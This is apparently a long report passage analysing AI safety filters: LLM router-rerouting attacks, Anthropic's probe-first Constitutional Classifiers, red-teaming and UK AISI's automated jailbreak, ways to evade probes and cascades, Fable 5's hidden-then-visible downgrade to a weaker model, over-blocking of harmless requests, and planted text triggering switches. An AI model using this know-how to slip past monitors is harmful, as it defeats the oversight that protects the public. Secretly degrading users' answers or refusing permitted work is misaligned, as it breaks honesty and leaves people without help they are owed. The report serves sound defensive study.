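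Strings of text developed on the open-source routers also worked on some commercial ones in late 2024. At Unify, they moved 79–91% of the questions that would have gone to the cheap model to the more expensive one, and raised the total cost by a factor of 1.7. At NotDiamond, they moved only 15–21%. At OpenRouter, nine of the 40 strings sent every question to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold, and the other 31 had no effect.

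The multiple depends partly on how much the router was saving. At worst, the company pays for the strong model on every question, as it would without a router. OpenRouter normally sent 96% of the test questions to its cheapest model, so its costs could rise by a larger multiple than those of Unify, which already sent about half to the expensive one. The danger is greatest for a company whose prices or computing capacity depend on the savings.

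Shafran and colleagues also tested a filter for improbable text. For one router, it caught 97% of the questions altered with the original strings and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. When they designed a string to look more natural, the filter caught none of the altered questions at the same threshold. The natural-looking strings rerouted fewer questions in some tests but still worked. A later study, *RerouteGuard* (2026), also found open-source routers vulnerable in three attack scenarios.

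A company could instead limit how often each customer reaches the strong model. This would cap the cost even if the company didn't recognise the attack, but it would penalise customers whose questions really are difficult. The company would also need time to learn what is normal for each customer, and an attacker could keep opening new accounts.

A router can weaken safety even when nobody manipulates it. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested routers on a standard set of harmful requests and found that most went to the weaker model, Mistral-7B, which complied with all of them. GPT-4o, the strong model, refused every request that used no special persuasion or automated attack. The routers chose a model based on difficulty, and a harmful request can be easy. An application with such a router needs a weaker model that can refuse harmful requests, or a separate safety check on every request.

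## A cheap filter that decides which chatbot exchanges get a closer look

Running a separate safety check on every request is expensive when the checker is itself a language model. In 2025 Anthropic began to guard some of its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, which read users' requests and Claude's answers and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are named after the "constitution" of written rules from which Anthropic generates their training examples. A *jailbreak* is a way of wording requests that gets a model to give answers its developer trained it to withhold. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

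*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that adds only about 1% to compute use. A lightweight first stage screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier.

### A probe inside the model

The first stage is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the numbers inside Claude while it works. (The name has nothing to do with probing by attackers.) A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called *activations*, which the model normally uses once and discards. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

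z = w · ψ + b

Here ψ is the list of activations from all the layers, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The score z corresponds to a probability that the exchange is harmful. A score of 0 means 50%, 3 means 95% and −3 means 5%.

The probe needs little computation because it uses activations Claude has already calculated. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate model would need about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

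Training the probe is harder, because each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, and harmful exchanges often begin innocently. If two exchanges open with the same words and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position in proportion to e^z, so a position that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The probe then receives almost no penalty for rating the opening as harmless, but a heavy penalty for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word doesn't raise the alarm.

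### From suspicion to refusal

The complete system works as follows:

1. The probe scores every exchange continuously while Claude writes its answer.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a second classifier, a specially trained version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system combines the two scores, as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

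The second classifier reads the request and the answer together. The first-generation classifiers judged them separately, and attackers had found ways to make each look harmless on its own.

In a month-long trial that began on 1 December 2025 on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05% of all exchanges. The second stage therefore cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received.

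The probe's score decides whether an exchange gets a second look, and then carries more than half the weight in the final score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe gives an exchange 1 and the classifier gives it 4, for a final score of 2.35. If an attacker lowers the probe's score to −1 and the system still escalates the exchange, the final score drops to 1.25. The classifier would have to give the exchange about 6.4 to bring the final score back to 2.35.

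### The limit of a two-stage filter

An exchange that the first stage does not escalate never reaches the second, however good the second is. For any kind of attack:

P(blocked) = P(escalated) × P(blocked once escalated)

The second stage's chance of detecting an attack cannot exceed the first stage's chance of escalating it. If the probe escalates 90% of a given type of attack and the second stage blocks 99% of those, the system blocks about 89%. A perfect second stage would raise that to only 90%. If attackers adapt so that the probe escalates only 20% of their attacks, the system can block at most 20%.

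An attacker can also try again after a refusal. If the system blocks 20% of attempts at random, someone who wants 30 answers needs about 38 attempts on average. To stop that person, the defender has to notice repeated refusals on the same account, which requires looking beyond single exchanges.

A safeguard against weapons needs to do much better than random selection, which here would escalate 5.5% of adapted attacks. Even a filter that escalated 10% of them would be of little use.

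For exchanges below the threshold, the remaining safeguard is Claude's own training to refuse, and it is a weak one. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that getting past a model's own refusals is much easier than getting past the classifiers.

### Four systems under attack

Anthropic tested four designs by *red-teaming*, or having people attack a system to find its faults. It offered outside participants up to $35,000 for jailbreaks that produced detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. An attack that worked on all eight was a *universal jailbreak*.

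| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Real requests refused | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, request and answer judged separately | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two stages, with a small language model first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
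| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The two middle rows suggest that a low-compute first stage lets testers find serious flaws sooner, but not at a higher rate. The third system sent only about 10% of traffic to its second stage, yet testers found serious flaws at the same rate as when the strong classifier read everything. They found them after an average of 33 hours of work, less than for the single classifier, whose only universal jailbreak had taken 100 hours.

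Other changes make this comparison uncertain. The third system had a newer classifier in its second stage, which may have caught attacks that the first stage missed. Anthropic also gave the testers sample questions with scoring guides and increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks, which could explain the faster discoveries even if the cascade had no weakness. It also replaced four of the eight questions.

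The newer classifier also accounts for much of the saving. The third system cost 5.4 times less than the second, but the better classifier alone would have cut the cost threefold. The rest of the redesign cut the remaining cost by a little under half. The small language model in the first stage still had to process every exchange and made up about 77% of the total cost, so replacing it with a probe saved much more.

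### How much the counts can show

These rates rest on very few discoveries. If discoveries occur at random, one discovery in 198,000 queries gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 28 per million, which includes the first generation's 18.7. Even if the final system had the third's rate of 8.8 per million, testers would have had a 48% chance of finding at most one flaw in that many queries. The fall from 8.8 to 5.1 is therefore hardly evidence of an improvement.

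The evidence is better for reading the request and answer together, which all three newer systems do. Testers found eight serious flaws in 993,000 queries to those systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 to the first generation. If the true rates were equal, a result this favourable to the newer systems would occur less than 5% of the time. But this calculation understates the uncertainty, because one persistent tester can send thousands of related queries.

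Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the fastest discovery against the final system took 30 hours, longer than the fastest against any other version. But that was the only discovery against the final system, so 30 hours is also its average, slightly below the third system's 33-hour average. The testers reported these times themselves.

Anthropic advertises an 87% fall in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the new architecture accounts for little of it. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first-generation design for the comparison, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. Both intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

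No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak of either two-stage system. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks of the third system, which has a small language model as its first stage, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty results are therefore better evidence of what its participants could do than of what the best available attackers could do. Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether the successful attacks got past the first stage or only the second. That information would show which stage most needs improvement.

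### Why the first stage may be hard to game

A classifier that refuses requests directly needs a high threshold, because every false positive annoys a user. The first stage of a cascade can have a much lower one, because a false positive only uses some extra computing. This makes the first stage harder to evade. An attack can get past a classifier that refuses 0.05% of traffic by staying out of the most suspicious 0.05%, but to get past the probe it has to stay out of the most suspicious 5.5%, or 10% in the earlier, stricter version.

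The signal also comes from the model that the attacker wants an answer from. A disguised request may confuse a small separate classifier but not Claude, which is a larger model. But Claude has to interpret the request to answer it usefully, and the probe reads the activations in which it does so. Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than the final output. This is plausible, but the published experiments don't test it separately.

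*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) suggests that the advantage has limits. It tested different probes on two open models, Llama and Mistral. On Llama, the probe caught every attack of two kinds designed to avoid it. It caught only 65% when attackers tried several versions and kept the lowest-scoring one, and 30% of those attacks succeeded. On Mistral, a more specialised probe caught none of the adapted attacks. An attacker using Claude normally sees only whether it refuses, not the probe's score, so searching for a low-scoring version is slower.

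Long inputs are another difficulty. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that existing probes struggled with the switch from short to long texts, so Google designed new ones to handle it. Cunningham and colleagues cut their stored examples to 20,000 tokens when they compared probes with other classifiers, so their comparison doesn't cover longer texts. Google also found that combining a probe with a language-model classifier gave the best accuracy while using little compute, so two companies have reached similar designs. Google uses probes to protect Gemini.

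The two stages also tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe performed almost as well as the Haiku-based classifier, and combining them worked better than using either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate language-model classifiers. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which matters less when the second stage can clear them.

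This difference helps only after escalation. If the probe scores an attack high enough to escalate but not to refuse, the classifier can supply the missing evidence. An attack that scores below the escalation threshold never reaches the classifier, even if the classifier would have easily detected it. The second stage therefore needs the low threshold to be useful. The stored exchanges also came from a fixed collection, so the attackers in them could not adapt to the probe.

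### What a disguise costs in quality

A disguise that gets a request past a classifier may make the chatbot's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by applying two attacks that had worked against first-generation classifiers to ordinary questions from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a disguise, 32.3% with one attack and 49% with the other.

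Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would get 25% right. Claude's advantage over guessing fell from 49 percentage points to 7 under the first attack and 24 under the second. An attacker who hides a request too well defeats their own purpose, like the spammer who deletes the link to get past a filter.

This loss of answer quality differs from the few dollars a thief pays for a stolen browser profile because it recurs with every answer, and spending more money doesn't remove it. It matters most in long projects, where one wrong step can ruin the rest. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relies on it partly for that reason. The report assumes that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, and notes that most known jailbreaks seem to make the answers worse.

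The gap between 32.3% and 49% is a reason for caution. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that attackers can probably find disguises that preserve more of the model's ability. They tested only two attacks, neither designed for the new system, and a multiple-choice test is an imperfect measure of practical help. A stronger model may also remain dangerous after losing half its advantage.

An attacker gains little by pushing the signal up. The safeguards cost about 1% as much as running Claude when 5.5% of exchanges reach the second stage, which accounts for nearly all of that cost. Escalating every exchange would raise the figure to roughly 18%. An attacker who sent harmless exchanges designed to look suspicious could therefore add about that much to the cost of each one, and would often be paying Anthropic for the answers.

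### OpenAI's filter by topic

OpenAI's 2025 documentation for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 describes a two-stage filter. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the first stage is a fast classifier that checks whether the content is about biology. Only exchanges on a dangerous topic go on to the second stage, which uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage instead checks for signs of a jailbreak or a harmful answer.

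Topic is easier to judge than harmful intent. An attacker who asks openly about a virus gains nothing by sounding like a student or a doctor, because the filter should escalate their conversations too. To avoid the second stage, the attacker has to hide that the conversation is about biology, which probably makes the answers worse. The response rule is also easier to explain and test, since reviewers will agree more often on whether a text concerns biology than on whether it is dangerous.

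The disadvantage is that the second stage has to check every harmless conversation about biology. This is practical if such conversations are a small share of traffic, but less so if many of the service's users are biologists or the developer adds more topics. Filtering by topic would be a poor protection against programming misuse, for example, because so much ordinary work involves programming.

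OpenAI's design has the same limit as Anthropic's, because an exchange that the first stage classifies as off-topic gets no closer look. Neither company has published a test of the two kinds of first stage against the same attackers, so it isn't clear which is harder to fool.

### Tests and failures later in 2026

The best safeguards were already taking longer to break before Anthropic published the new design. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time UK AISI needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. But UK AISI's testers still broke every system they tried.

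In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated attack that defeated both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that checks requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. The attacker only needed to know whether each attempt was blocked. The attack took about 660,000 queries and cost $330 against Anthropic's classifiers, and took about 800,000 queries and cost $210 against OpenAI's. With some basic prompting, answers from Anthropic's model scored an average of 68% on a scale that rewards specific technical details. A disguise usually lowers the quality of the answers, but evidently not enough to make this attack useless.

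UK AISI reports that 3,700 hours of human red-teaming produced one complete success against Anthropic's system. That result fits the first generation of the system better than the version with a probe, so it may not apply directly to the latter. The attack's low price is also misleading, because developing it took months. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. UK AISI's accounts were also exempt from bans, and an ordinary account would probably have been closed long before reaching 660,000 queries.

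UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many exchanges instead of judging each one alone. Hundreds of thousands of attempts are hard to hide unless the attacker can spread them over many accounts. Both companies have added measures against this attack.

Government testers sometimes have more information than a real attacker would. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the testers could see the classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. Such tests better show how the system would perform after a leak, or against someone who had learned to predict the scores. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, UK AISI seems to be much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources.

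The bounty programme has continued, with rewards of up to $45,000 and an average of more than 100 participants a month. In its February report, Anthropic said it knew of no universal jailbreak made public since May 2025. Testers had found some privately, and Anthropic said it had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. Slow fixes are a particular problem with universal jailbreaks because an attacker can collect many answers before the defender changes the classifier.

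Anthropic has since reused the design against cyberattacks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a probe that screens all traffic and a second classifier that helps decide what to block. Blocked requests usually go to a weaker model. On a test in which the model tries to exploit flaws in browser software, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, so the probe must have escalated at least 99% of them. But the test measures hacking ability and the attempts were not disguised, so the result applies only to naive attacks. The safeguards also took an average of 27 turns to react, by which time the model could have done some of the work. After separate red-teaming, Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards was extremely difficult but possible.

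A mistake in the surrounding software can make the filter irrelevant. Cunningham and colleagues warned that such errors can be as effective as a jailbreak. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological classifiers did not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors who gave feedback on its models (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access.

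Anthropic later searched the conversations with a model, which marked 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, and staff who read those 62 found no clear misuse. But many of the outside firms that vetted the contractors had no screening that could stop someone who wanted to make a weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job at one of them.

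## A chatbot that hands suspicious requests to a weaker model

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names, with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Classifiers check every exchange with Fable 5, using the same probe-first design as the newer Constitutional Classifiers. When they flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers it instead.

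Handing a request to a weaker model is gentler than refusing it. If the classifiers flag a harmless user by mistake, the user still gets a decent answer. A flagged attacker gets only what Opus 4.8 would have given anyone, and Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards. An attacker who fools the classifiers therefore gains the difference in ability between the two models. That difference is large in cybersecurity, where Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates the unrestricted model above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws.

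At launch the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8. A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of exchanges that the Constitutional Classifiers refused in their trial. CovertSwarm's *Claude Fable 5*, a commentary from a security company, points out that an office worker would hardly notice the 5%, but that people who do security work make such requests as part of their job.

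### The safety margin

Defenders and attackers do many of the same things. To find out whether a company's network is safe, for example, professional testers try to break into it. Work that can serve either side is called *dual use*, and it makes requests hard to sort. After the launch Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should stop:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
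|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
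| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

(An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission.)

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, mostly from the low-risk category. It calls these the *safety margin*. Fable 5 answers only requests that look clearly safe, and its margin was much larger than any earlier model's.

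Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 10, with clearly harmful requests at 8 or more, ambiguous ones between 5 and 8, and harmless ones that touch on security between 3 and 5. If the threshold is 5, a disguise that lowers every score by 2 lets through requests that would normally score up to 7, including many ambiguous ones. If the threshold is 3, the same disguise lets through only requests that would normally score below 5, all of them harmless. An attacker who wants help with a request that scores 8 then has to lower its score by more than 5 points instead of more than 3.

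The margin forces an adversary to lower the score further, but it doesn't make the classifier more accurate, and harmless users who score between 3 and 5 are sent to the weaker model. It protects against disguises that lower the score a little. It does much less against a universal jailbreak, which would lower the score of a whole class of harmful requests far enough to pass. It also depends on the score ranking requests roughly by danger. A dangerous task that looks like routine debugging may score 2 without any disguise, in which case the margin doesn't help.

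The first stage of the Constitutional Classifiers could also have a low threshold, because a false positive there only used some extra computing. Fable 5's threshold determines which model answers, so users notice false positives. *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026) collected early complaints, including ones from a developer who typed "hi" and was switched to Opus 4.8, an immunology professor who had trouble with the word "cancer", and a botanist who was calculating photosynthesis. The day after launch, the question "What is protein?" also caused a switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. A day later, Fable 5 answered it normally.

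Anthropic expected mistakes of this kind. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). But this caution also gives honest users a reason to manipulate the signal. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), an analysis for business customers, predicted that the first document security teams shared would be a list of prompts that avoid the switch to the weaker model. If professionals circulate such prompts to do their ordinary work, attackers can use them too.

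### From launch to suspension and return

Before launch, outside participants spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. Fable 5 also complied with none of the harmful requests that one testing partner sent, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing, and Anthropic said at launch that it probably could not rule one out.

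Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June the Department of Commerce imposed export controls, according to Stratfor's *U.S.: Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, three days after launch.

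Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company understood the jailbreak to be essentially a request that the model read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that recalling models over one would halt new releases across the industry.

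Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to its strongest model and had stayed within the safety margin.

This is good evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because weaker models can find easy flaws too, and the tests don't show whether the same prompts would have worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic's list also puts writing exploits in the high-risk category, so the one demonstration seems to have gone beyond the margin, although it was harmless in practice.

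The government's reasons are harder to assess because the public explanation came mainly from Anthropic. An official who saw a bypass within three days of launch might reasonably have worried about what the next one would unlock. Shutting off the model for every customer was still a drastic response to a few flaws that other models could find. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) is more critical of the company, noting that people had bypassed the restriction within days.

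Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report and said it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also produced more false positives in routine coding and debugging. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

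The 99% figure is for one known technique, which the developer had trained the classifier to catch. Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 with old and new attacks showed how much such a figure can overstate a defence's strength. A better measure would be how long Amazon's researchers needed to find another way to get past the classifier.

Forrester criticized who controls the safeguard, not how strong it is. Companies that use Fable 5 depend on it, but Anthropic operates it and alone sets its scope and sensitivity, with no real public governance. A customer can't lower the threshold for its own security team or raise it for everyone else.

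### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Much of the dispute in June was about how serious the bypass was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
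- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The sum gives a provisional level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough by itself, if no quick fix exists, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others.

The severity level is also a signal, because Anthropic proposes to use it to decide how quickly to respond. The developer has an interest in a low rating. The one-way rule stops the developer from arguing the final level down, but someone still has to choose the four scores, and a zero for the first ends the assessment at CJS-0.

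That first score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover it in December 2021 would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. Amazon's technique, as Anthropic describes it, would probably score zero too. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it also means that the same jailbreak is rated less serious whenever a competitor releases a stronger model with weaker safeguards.

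### Narrowing the margin

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and that the two overlap. For example, scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The broad block let Anthropic release the model for other purposes weeks or months sooner than if it had waited for a more precise classifier.

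In August, a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests switched to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results and understand symptoms. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little.

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, continued the trend toward fewer blocked requests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

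Both things can be true, but the fall in blocks doesn't show that they are. A classifier that separates safe requests from dangerous ones more accurately will block fewer requests, and so will the old classifier with a higher threshold. Ordinary users would notice the same improvement either way. Only testing with attacks designed for the new version can show whether it is also easier to attack.

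### Whether to tell users about a downgrade

When Fable 5 hands over a request about cybersecurity or biology, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Anthropic at first planned to treat people developing advanced language models differently. The system card said that Fable 5 would give them less effective help without telling them.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Late on 10 June, the day after launch, Anthropic backed down and said that these requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 as well. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert credited the company for the quick change but did not think this fully restored trust.

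Anthropic kept the safeguard secret because attackers can learn from a visible one. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". An invisible safeguard can cover a narrower set of requests and produce very few false positives, because attackers can't easily find out which requests it covers. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that making the safeguard visible meant covering more requests, so it would catch more harmless machine-learning work.

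Probing is a real concern, because UK AISI's automated attack on the Constitutional Classifiers needed only to know whether each attempt was blocked, and a notice about the switch gives an attacker the same information. Withholding the notice hides this only partly, since an attacker can attach a disguise to tasks with known solutions and count how many the model gets right. If the full model solves 80% of such tasks and the degraded one 50%, about 25 tasks are enough to tell which one is answering, with roughly a 5% chance of error either way. Secrecy would then multiply the number of queries needed by about 25, raising UK AISI's 660,000 to 16.5 million. That many queries would be much harder to hide from the company, but not impossible in principle.

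Keeping the measure secret does the most harm to honest users, because they aren't testing for it. A researcher who compares models may unknowingly publish wrong results, and a programmer may spend days looking for a mistake that the model made on purpose. Neither can report a false positive they don't know about, so the developer also loses complaints that would help it correct the classifier. Anthropic was probably right to give up the secrecy.

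A company can instead make probing more expensive while keeping the switch visible. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that customers now pay for some requests that the classifiers block before any answer appears. The charge applies to biology, distillation and language-model development, where false positives are rarest, and Anthropic says it is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens. At that price, 660,000 blocked requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $5,300. That is 16 times the cost of UK AISI's attack, but it would hardly stop a well-funded group, and closing the attacker's accounts would do more.

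Anthropic also retains all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had promised no retention. This lets it look for attacks that are spread over many requests. It also reduces privacy for everyone, including customers whose requests never look suspicious.

### Text that the user did not write

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results, stored memories and material from connected services. Otherwise, an attacker could put a forbidden request in a document and ask the model to follow it. But this gives anyone who can add text to what the model reads some influence over the signal. Anthropic's help page warns that content the user didn't type can trigger a block.

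Someone could exploit this by pushing the signal up, as the unscrupulous merchant did with a rival's network traffic. For instance, someone writing a malicious program could fill it with passages that look like requests for help with a cyberattack. A defender who asked Fable 5 to analyse the program might then get a response from Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic intends to allow malware analysis, but the planted text would be meant to make the request look like something else. A competitor could plant similar text in a public web page or a shared code library.

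After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back. If the suspicious text is still in the conversation, the classifiers may flag it again. Users can turn off automatic switching, but then a blocked request pauses the conversation, which may be worse than a weaker model for a program that works unattended overnight.

The damage is smaller than a refusal would cause, since the victim can still use Opus 4.8, but it is hard to prevent without making the classifier easier to fool. If the classifier gave less weight to text from files and web pages, attackers would put their requests there. A developer could show users which passage caused the switch so that they could remove it, but this would also help anyone trying to learn what the classifier reacts to.

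### Checking the person instead of the request

A criminal and a tester with the owner's permission can ask for an exploit in identical words, so no classifier can tell them apart from the request alone. Anthropic therefore relaxes the safeguards for people whose identity and work it has checked. Axios reported in June that OpenAI was already vetting security researchers and organisations before giving them access to models that could speed up their defensive work.

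Anthropic's scheme grew out of two programmes. Project Glasswing gave organisations that maintain critical software access to an early version of Mythos, and a separate programme served security professionals. In October the company combined them into one programme with three levels of access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Blanco (2026), in *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*, calls the levels Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Anthropic says business customers can apply for any level, while customers on personal and small-team plans can apply only for Defense Access. A similar programme exists for the life sciences.

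An attacker can reword a request in seconds but can't easily fake a record of public work, which takes years to build. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by the safeguards in the morning and approved by Anthropic within three hours. Based on the first people admitted, the newsletter suggests that approval depended on public work clearly linked to an organisation, such as published research, conference talks or credited discoveries of flaws. Probing is also slower, because each application gives the company a name.

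However, identity shows who is responsible for an account, but not what that person wants today or who is typing. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, a help page for a popular code editor, says that an organisation's administrator has to create a group and apply on its behalf. The safeguards are then off for everyone in the group, so it matters a lot how carefully the administrator chooses its members. A thief who takes over a member's account gets the same access, and the trade in stolen browser profiles shows that there is a market for such accounts.

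This problem grows with the number of users. Suppose, with invented figures, that a programme admits 500 organisations with 20 users each, and that each year one user in 2,000 turns malicious or loses control of an account. Among the 10,000 users, there would be about five such cases a year, each involving access to abilities that the public version is designed to withhold. Anthropic's loosely vetted contractors, who had unfiltered access, were a real example of the problem.

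Verified users therefore need monitoring too. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without the usual filters. For these requests, Cursor can't honour its customers' ban on data retention. Some organisations with good reasons to use the models may refuse those terms.

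Identity checks also shut out capable people who lack credentials, such as students and newcomers to the field. And they work only for facts the company can establish. The order of 12 June made nationality the signal, and Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it couldn't determine users' nationalities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls for evaluating users' nationality.

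Anthropic has a less formal version of the same idea for its Opus models. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company is working to reduce false positives, partly by considering "a range of account trust signals", but doesn't list the signals. If they include a history of harmless use, an attacker could build trust with ordinary requests and then use it to make a dangerous one, much as dishonest marketplace sellers build up good ratings before cheating buyers.

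A company can also limit the task instead of judging the request or the person. Since August, business customers have been able to run Mythos inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs. With Mythos 5.2, they can do this without joining the verification programme. The user gets the strong model's findings but can't direct it to attack a live network. A customer might still scan someone else's code and misuse the results, so the protection depends on how well the product checks who owns the code.

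## Safety tiers for AI set by tests and by training compute

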